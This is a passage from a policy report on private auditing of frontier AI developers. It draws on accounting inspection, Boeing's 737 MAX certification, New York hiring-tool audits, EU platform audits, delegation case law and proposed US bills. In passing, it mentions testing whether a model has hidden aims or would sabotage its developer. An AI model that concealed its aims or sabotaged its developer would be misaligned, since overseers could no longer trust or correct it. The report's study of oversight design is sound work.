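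Publishing the results of PCAOB inspections may have mattered less than the inspections. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies choosing an auditor paid little attention to the PCAOB's reports, which contain no overall grade and leave out criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls if the firm has fixed the problems. A body supervising AI auditors could publish a grade for each one, although with so few auditors, a bad grade might be hard to act on.

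Inspectors can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB staff it had hired and from a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training tests. People who can evaluate frontier models are much scarcer than accountants, so an AI inspectorate would face a worse version of this problem.

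### Would it work for AI?

On balance, the evidence favours inspections. PCAOB inspectors check whether an auditor had enough evidence for its conclusion, an approach that would suit AI particularly well. An inspector of AI auditors could open METR's file on Anthropic and check whether the evidence supported a finding of low risk, without first establishing how dangerous Claude is. Reviewing the file is a reasonable substitute for repeat measurements like those in the Gujarat experiment, which are harder to make in AI.

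An inspector needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. The PCAOB has detailed auditing standards, and the accounts being audited must follow detailed accounting rules. An AI inspectorate would at first have to rely largely on its staff's judgement, and the people it criticised could say that their own judgement was just as good.

The PCAOB's power also depends on laws that require listed companies to have an audit and allow only registered firms to do it. California has enacted a version of the registration rule but does not require developers to have an audit. Removing an auditor from its registry will end that firm's covered audits, but developers can choose not to be audited. If California makes independent testing compulsory, removal will become a much more serious sanction. It may also become harder to use, because there are so few qualified evaluators.

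Government approval of its standards would give an AI inspectorate more authority than an association of evaluators would have, but it would expose the inspectorate to politics. The SEC removed the chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2021, after a change of administration, and his successor resigned at the SEC chairman's request in 2025. That year, the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

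## May a state hand oversight to private bodies?

A state usually may, as long as public officials set the policy and can overrule the private body. American federal courts and the EU's Court of Justice have each reached some version of this rule. But governments want private evaluators for frontier AI because too few of their own staff understand the models, and an official who can't follow a finding is poorly placed to overrule it.

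Anthropic can currently ignore METR's conclusions about it. If a law made the release of the next Claude depend on METR's agreement, METR would hold something close to a public office. A mistaken refusal could cost Anthropic billions of dollars. If METR approved a model that turned out to be dangerous, the people it harmed could reasonably ask why the state had let METR decide.

### From encouragement to a condition of sale

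Governments can back private judgements with more or less force. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | Example | Effect of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Official encouragement | White House Accord of September 2026 | Bad publicity, perhaps official displeasure |
| Legal benefit for those audited | Connecticut's pilot scheme for private certification | The company loses an advantage in court |
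| Compulsory audit by a private firm | Illinois's law on annual audits of major frontier developers | Usually none on the release itself |
| Private certification as a condition of sale | American rules for radio transmitters | The company can't sell the product |

On 29 September, six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. Each company promised four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, assessments by an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors. The committee is to receive reports from the auditors and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump,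 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

The promise about directors may be the most useful, because it lets auditors bypass the managers they audit. But the companies still choose their own auditors. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the document does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

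The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force in December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

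The White House has been developing a framework for vetting frontier models before release and planned to share it only with selected companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse such a scheme, even if the government only encourages them to take part. The secrecy also shows that public bodies are not automatically more open about their criteria than private ones.

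According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Companies can go without a certificate, but they may have much less choice if insurers and large customers start to require one.

A company under a compulsory audit must give the auditor access, but it still decides whether to release the model, even after a damning report. Under compulsory certification, the auditor can veto the release. Most of the legal difficulties concern certification.

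### Regulatory markets

The best-known proposal for private oversight of AI would go further and let private bodies write many of the rules. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants. For self-driving cars, this might be a maximum rate of accidents.
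2. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators, and must show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company in the field has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one, and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they comply.
5. The government monitors the results, and suspends or withdraws the licences of regulators that fall short.

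Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and competing private bodies would find the cheapest and most effective way of staying within that limit. This should suit a technology that changes faster than legislatures can update the law. Clark's own company would be one of those regulated, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient private regulator, so the regulators will compete on leniency. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government decides which regulators stay in business. A regulator that is lenient with its clients will miss the government's targets and lose its licence, so it has to compete by finding better ways to meet them. Hadfield and Clark also want enough regulators in the market to make it practical for the government to shut one down.

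That answer works for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90 per cent chance. The government would probably see two clean records and have no grounds to withdraw either licence. To tell the regulators apart, it would have to check their work directly, which takes the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

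In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a game-theoretic model to study private regulators' incentives. They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies learn to behave when regulators put in more effort, which leaves less to catch, so regulators no longer earn enough to justify the effort. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This also requires the government to be able to find what the regulators missed.

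### What US federal law allows

The main American precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers, acting with miners' representatives, set wages and hours that bound every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", partly because the people setting the terms had interests opposed to those of the businesses they bound. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940 because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

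Whether a public body keeps the final say can depend on the details of the law, as recent disputes over horseracing show. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the arrangement in November 2022. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change or cancel the Authority's rules, and three appeals courts then accepted the rulemaking.

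The same three courts disagreed about enforcement. The Authority investigated suspected violations and brought cases itself, and the FTC could review the penalties afterwards. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought this gave the FTC enough control, but the Fifth Circuit did not, because the Authority, a private body, could search a stable or start a case without any official's agreement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of a decision it had just made about telephone subsidies.

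In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a scheme in which a federal agency relies on a private company's estimates. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, and the private company estimates how much the fund will need. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the figures take effect. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the company gives advice and the FCC makes the decisions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that there is a separate rule against delegating to private parties.

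In this decision, the Court allowed a private body's figures to take effect unless an official steps in, so an AI statute that treats audits the same way might also survive a legal challenge. But checking whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer is much harder than checking a forecast of telephone subsidies in 14 days.

### State law and EU law

The federal rule doesn't bind states when they delegate their own powers. Each state has its own constitution and tests, which matters because states have passed most American laws on AI audits. California's courts generally ask whether the legislature settled the fundamental questions itself and provided safeguards against abuse. Texas is stricter. In 1997 its supreme court struck down a delegation to a private foundation that cotton growers had set up to eradicate the boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton. The court listed eight factors,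 including whether a public body can meaningfully review the private one's actions, whether the people affected have a voice, and whether the private body has a financial interest in its decisions.

EU law on this question starts from Meroni, a case the Court of Justice decided in 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. The Italian steelmaker Meroni objected to what it had to pay, and the Court sided with the company. Under the Meroni doctrine, an EU institution can delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and it must be able to review their use strictly. It can't delegate discretion wide enough to make policy, or use delegation to escape duties it would have if it exercised the powers itself, such as giving reasons.

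The Court relaxed the *Meroni* doctrine somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency restrict short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, under conditions set by law. But that agency is a public body, which the Court said distinguished it from the bodies in *Meroni*. A private AI auditor should therefore expect the stricter version of the doctrine to apply. The doctrine concerns powers that EU institutions hand over, so it is less clear how far it limits notified bodies, which member states authorise.

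### An auditor whose finding decides a release

A law could make the release of Larch, the fictional model introduced at the start of this report, depend on a private auditor. Whether courts would uphold the law would probably depend on which questions the auditor decides and who can overrule the auditor.

| What the auditor does | US federal law | EU law, if an EU institution delegates the power |
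|---|---|---|
| Reports to an official, who decides | Lawful | Lawful |
| Decides whether Larch passes a test that the government wrote, subject to official review | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Decides whether Larch's risk is acceptable, with no official review | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |

The middle row has good precedents. In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), the Fifth Circuit accepted a rule that required private actuaries to certify certain Medicaid contracts, using their profession's own standards, before federal officials would approve them. The officials still made the final decision. Private bodies also certify radio transmitters, but they apply limits that the FCC wrote, and the FCC can overturn their certificates.

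Few tests of this kind exist for frontier AI. An official could write one for whether a safeguard was switched on, and perhaps for how often it fails, but nobody can yet write one for whether a model has hidden aims. METR and Anthropic have disagreed even over a threshold that Anthropic had defined in some detail. On the largest risks, the auditor would be deciding how much danger the public should accept, the kind of choice that both legal systems tend to reserve for public bodies.

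The concern in *Carter Coal* about rivals could also apply to AI assessors. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. If Goodfire could block OpenAI's releases, OpenAI could argue that Congress had given a competitor power over it.

An auditor would face further problems in Texas because courts there would consider what role the people affected had in its decisions, and frontier evaluators usually give them none. In California, a statute that only required models to be "safe" might leave too many fundamental questions to the auditor, but one that defined the risks and allowed an appeal would be much easier to defend.

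### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows how a delegation can satisfy these tests and still fail. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid a unit of about 1,500 people to check that its designs met federal safety rules, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. The FAA wrote the rules, could take back any task, and issued the final approval for each type of aircraft.

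The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. During development, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the tail much further, while relying on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

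Delegation contributed to the failure in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS, the aircraft's flight control software, well enough. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the company unit that did certification work for the FAA. A US House committee reported that 39 per cent of the unit's members who answered a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived potential undue pressure.

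But some of the worst errors concerned a decision that the FAA had kept. FAA staff decided how much training pilots needed for the new aircraft, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how powerful it had become. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff, though a jury acquitted the only one charged. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, so more public control would not have been enough by itself.

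Congress changed the system in December 2020:

- The FAA now approves each member of a manufacturer's certification unit and gives them an FAA adviser.
- Managers who interfere with members' certification work face fines.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

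The FAA took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019 and began to return part of that work in September 2025. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported on the Boeing unit that does such work for the FAA. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish the unit's members through pay and furlough decisions.

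Boeing's unit was more like a company's release board than like METR, because its members depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. An outside auditor does not face that pressure but can still be deceived, as the FAA was. The duty to disclose would therefore help in AI whoever does the auditing. For example, an AI company might have to tell its auditor whenever it changes a safeguard the auditor has already tested.

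The FAA's limit on delegating the review of new features would be harder to apply to AI. Aircraft designs change slowly, so the FAA can delegate the routine work and keep the novel parts. Frontier models have novel features in almost every generation. An AI regulator that followed the FAA's rule would have to make most of the important judgements itself, and would need many more experts than governments now employ.

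### The three federal bills

Three bills before Congress in late 2026 divide the work differently between government and private evaluators. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main evaluators | How the government can stop a model |
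|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; under revision | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December | Evaluations under the new regulator | It refuses approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | It blocks dangerous models |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, relies most heavily on private bodies. As introduced, it would require a yearly audit of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenues above $50 million. Companies with at least $10 billion of such spending and revenues above $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards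 are good enough.

The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the regulator at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another week to give its opinion of that response. The bill would penalise a company for failing to hire a verifier or to answer it. It does not expressly penalise a company for rejecting a recommendation, although the regulator's own rules might.

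If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. After making a written finding, the Secretary alone could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Because a public official makes the final decision, the bill should do well under the federal cases.

The bill leaves verifiers a great deal of discretion, however, because it treats safeguards as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model might speed up the search for cancer drugs but have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, but people disagree about how to weigh that against the drugs, and about whether an average is the right way to think about a pandemic. The regulator would review each verifier's methods before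 granting a licence, and could order further assessments to check its findings. How far this limited verifiers' discretion would depend largely on how thorough the reviews were.

The bill also addresses the objection to regulatory markets. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This is close to what Bova and colleagues recommend, because it punishes verifiers for problems they miss.

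The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary in charge of licensing without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce and says the difference is probably an accident of drafting. Confirmation would give the official a little more independence. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an emergency order but could ignore the advice, so a company with connections in the Secretary's office might avoid an order that the experts wanted.

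The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three.

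Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. By contrast, when the government can only issue emergency orders, a company can release a model unless the government intervenes. Schiff thinks voluntary promises can't hold because careful companies risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The same pressure could lead companies to choose lenient auditors, which is also a reason to prefer public approval to private certification.

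The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where METR and Apollo now work by invitation. This would raise the fewest questions about delegating oversight to private bodies but require the most government staff. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell proposed another approach in October. NIST would write standards for dangerous systems, and independent auditors would verify compliance before release. Government and independent experts would also test the models. This approach would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than any other that gives private auditors a large role, because the auditors would be applying public rules. But it depends on NIST being able to write the standards, and nobody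 has yet written them for the hardest risks.

Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump favours self-policing and has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Unless he changes his mind or Congress overrides a veto, federal policy on private auditors will still rest on the Accord.

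## What happened where private audits became compulsory?

New York City and the European Union require some companies to hire private auditors. New York's audits cover software that screens job applicants, and the EU's cover the largest online platforms. Researchers have studied the published results, which provide evidence of how companies and auditors behave when the law requires audits, though neither regime deals with catastrophic risk.

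### What a New York audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 passed in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

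According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors.

The main calculation is the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of applicants the tool selected in each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's share by the highest group's share. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 42 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

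American officials have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under the city's guidance, an employer doesn't have to act on a bad result, though it may still be liable under other discrimination laws, as Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance On Law* (2023) explains. The law relies on publicity to help applicants avoid biased tools and to make employers want better numbers.

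The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- It covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age, disability or pregnancy.
- Auditors may omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.
- For scoring tools it uses the median, even if the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent.
- It does not test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

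Auditors may also combine data from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for allowing this, because a combined figure can hide bias in each job. For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for an engineering job, but 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for a nursing job. The disadvantaged group in each job has an impact ratio of 0.6. Across both jobs, the tool advances 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is a perfect 1.

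Even with a formula this exact, auditors have to use judgement. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Most employers published nothing

The first large study of compliance was *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students looked up 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

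The students found no audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but the study could not show that any of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have sent their notices by email, or posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Most importantly, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and a manager's opinion 60 per cent would generally be exempt. Another employer could use the same software, reverse the weights and need an audit. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of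 the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with low ratios could be evidence in one. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

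This may explain why the early reports looked so good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors in the companion study thought many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general, and they can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### Inside 116 audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching turned up 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier study's result, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted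 here if even one is low.

The biggest weakness was missing data. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. This happened to some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several the auditors left out far more applicants than they counted.

Suppose 20 more people had applied in the first example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, it would have advanced 42 of 120 women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If all 20 were women the tool advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.03.

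Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. The city's guidance forbids auditors to fill the gaps with inferred data, so an auditor who follows the rules can still produce a nearly meaningless ratio.

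Some audits were also bad because of their test data. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data, but it sets no standards for it. One audit gave made-up applicants randomly generated scores, which carry no information about the tool and, with enough applicants, will make almost any tool look fair. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

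An auditor could exploit this freedom to please the employer, who chooses and pays the auditor. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it had no demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. But employers can withhold bad reports, so nobody can tell from the published ones how often auditors are lenient. Researchers in the Gujarat experiment could measure false reporting because they took their own readings at the chimneys, and nobody has done the equivalent in New York.

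### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. To find out what happened to them, the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits.)

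The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about auditors' independence, data and methods. The department had not used its own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Because all 32 had published something, the checks couldn't detect employers that ignored the law entirely.

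The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, more technical advice and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to investigate why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and argued there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Limited resources are a fair reason, but the lack of evidence is a weak one, because the design of the law makes such evidence very hard to get and the department isn't looking for it.

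### New York in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive, though not obviously about hiring tools. Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and in September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That month the department won a $131.5 million settlement from the delivery company DoorDash.

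Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and two other city agencies declared that a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but mentions no case under it. The consumer protection rules in the department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) cover hidden fees, subscriptions, funeral prices and tax preparers, but not hiring tools. More staff will help the department deal with employers that plainly break the law, but it would have to change the definition of a covered tool to reach employers that have decided their tools fall outside it.

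In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. This gives employers a stronger reason to replace a biased tool, but it may also give them a stronger reason to hide an unfavorable audit.

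### Platform audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with scope because the European Commission designates by name the platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as handling reports of illegal content, keeping a public archive of adverts, and reducing "systemic" risks, for example to children or elections.

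The platform chooses its auditor. For the first round of reports, published in late 2024, Meta hired the accounting firm EY to audit Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok hired KPMG. An auditor can't charge a fee that depends on its findings or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. In the previous 12 months, it can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters it audits. Unrelated services are allowed, so a firm could give a platform tax advice and audit it in the same year.

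For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The overall opinion uses the same three grades, and a single negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that breaks one minor reporting rule can therefore get the same overall grade as one that ignores a serious danger to children, so readers have to look at the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

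If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform must take the necessary measures to implement them (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). But the platform may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes an alternative. It must set out what it will do within a month. It then publishes the audit and its response, with confidential material removed, and sends the full versions to the Commission. The regulator therefore sees every bad result, which is a big improvement on New York, where the city keeps no collection of audits.

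*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined first-round audit reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that the auditors' methods were inconsistent and lacked technical depth on AI systems. One of the rules it looked at requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. An auditor can check that the option appears in the settings and read the company's description of it. A better test would be to create accounts with different habits, switch profiling off, and measure whether their feeds still differ. The paper recommends simulating users in this way.

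Other researchers have proposed different checks. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) argues for sampling what a platform shows people and checking whether it is legal. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tests whether the data Instagram publishes under the Act are consistent with each other, which outsiders can do without the company's permission.

Vague criteria are a bigger problem here than in New York. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but nobody has defined how much compulsive scrolling by teenagers is too much. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance. An auditor who adopts those benchmarks checks the platform against the platform's own reading of the law, much as evaluators often have to judge a frontier company by the safety framework it wrote.

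### Audits and the Commission's own cases

The Commission's best-known cases did not start with audits. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, and against TikTok and Meta in the first half of 2024, before any platform had published an audit. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and to appeal against moderation decisions. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of adverts and obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

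Some first-round auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so on some of the most disputed questions there is no auditor's opinion to compare with the Commission's. Their caution is understandable, since an accounting firm has little to gain from contradicting a regulator in the middle of a case.

These cases show that the Commission could build serious cases without the auditors, but not that the auditors missed what it found. Audits may be more useful for routine duties that the Commission has no time to check on every platform every year, such as telling users why their posts were removed.

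### Which failures had which causes

Each cause calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell why most New York employers published no audit | Employers' discretion over whether the law applies | Make every employer declare which hiring software it uses and how |
| New York employers can keep bad audits to themselves | Weak enforcement, and the fear of lawsuits | Send every audit to the regulator |
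| Missing and combined data make New York's ratios unreliable | Badly chosen criteria | Limit the share of missing data and require a ratio for each job |
| Some New York auditors used meaningless test data | Loose criteria, perhaps made worse by auditors' incentives | Set standards for test data and have someone else repeat a sample of audits |
| First-round EU audits of AI systems lacked depth | Vague criteria | Specify tests, such as simulated users |

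Gerchick and colleagues recommend a version of the second remedy, in which employers submit their audits to the enforcement agency and the agency posts them all on a public website. This would work better if auditors submitted the audits directly, because an employer could still withhold a report that outsiders didn't know existed.

In New York, employers' discretion and weak enforcement probably did the most damage, because the quality of auditors makes no difference when an employer can decide it doesn't need an audit. There is less evidence about the effect of auditors' incentives. In both places the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat, but bad rules and inexperience could explain most of the poor work found so far.

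### Companion chatbots in California

The next test will be SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), it requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to as they would to a friend. Operators must also assess the risks to children every year. In the June version of the bill, which CalMatters summarises, the duties began in July 2027 and applied before an operator released a new or substantially changed chatbot.

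The law is more likely to work than New York's in some respects. It puts the duty on the company that runs the chatbot, whereas a New York employer usually rents its hiring software and can't give an auditor access to its inner workings. Children can sue if a violation causes them actual harm, as can their parents, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on a public agency. Auditors' work should also be easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk. A second auditor could pose as a 13-year-old, hold the same kinds of conversation about self-harm or sex, and compare the results.

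But operators may try to avoid the audit by arguing that their product is a general assistant, not a companion. Many people use the same chatbot for homework and companionship, so a vague boundary between the two could give operators the kind of discretion that New York's employers have.

The audit reports will also be confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). This may make operators more willing to let auditors look closely, because bad results will not be published. However, outsiders discovered the random scores and missing applicants in New York by reading published audits. If California's auditors do equally poor work, parents and researchers will not be able to discover it that way.

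## How can a decision be challenged?

An AI company can usually contest an auditor's findings before the public reads them. If the company closes a user's account, the user can appeal, but only to the company. People outside the company have almost no way to contest its decision to release a model. Brundage and colleagues write that those most affected by frontier AI have "little ability to scrutinize or contest" the outcomes.

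Courts and public agencies have long experience of what makes a challenge fair. The details vary with the country and with what is at stake, but six elements recur:

1. Notice: the people affected learn of the decision early enough to do something about it.
2. Reasons: the decision-maker explains which rule it applied and what evidence it relied on.
3. A chance to answer: those affected can correct the facts and argue their side.
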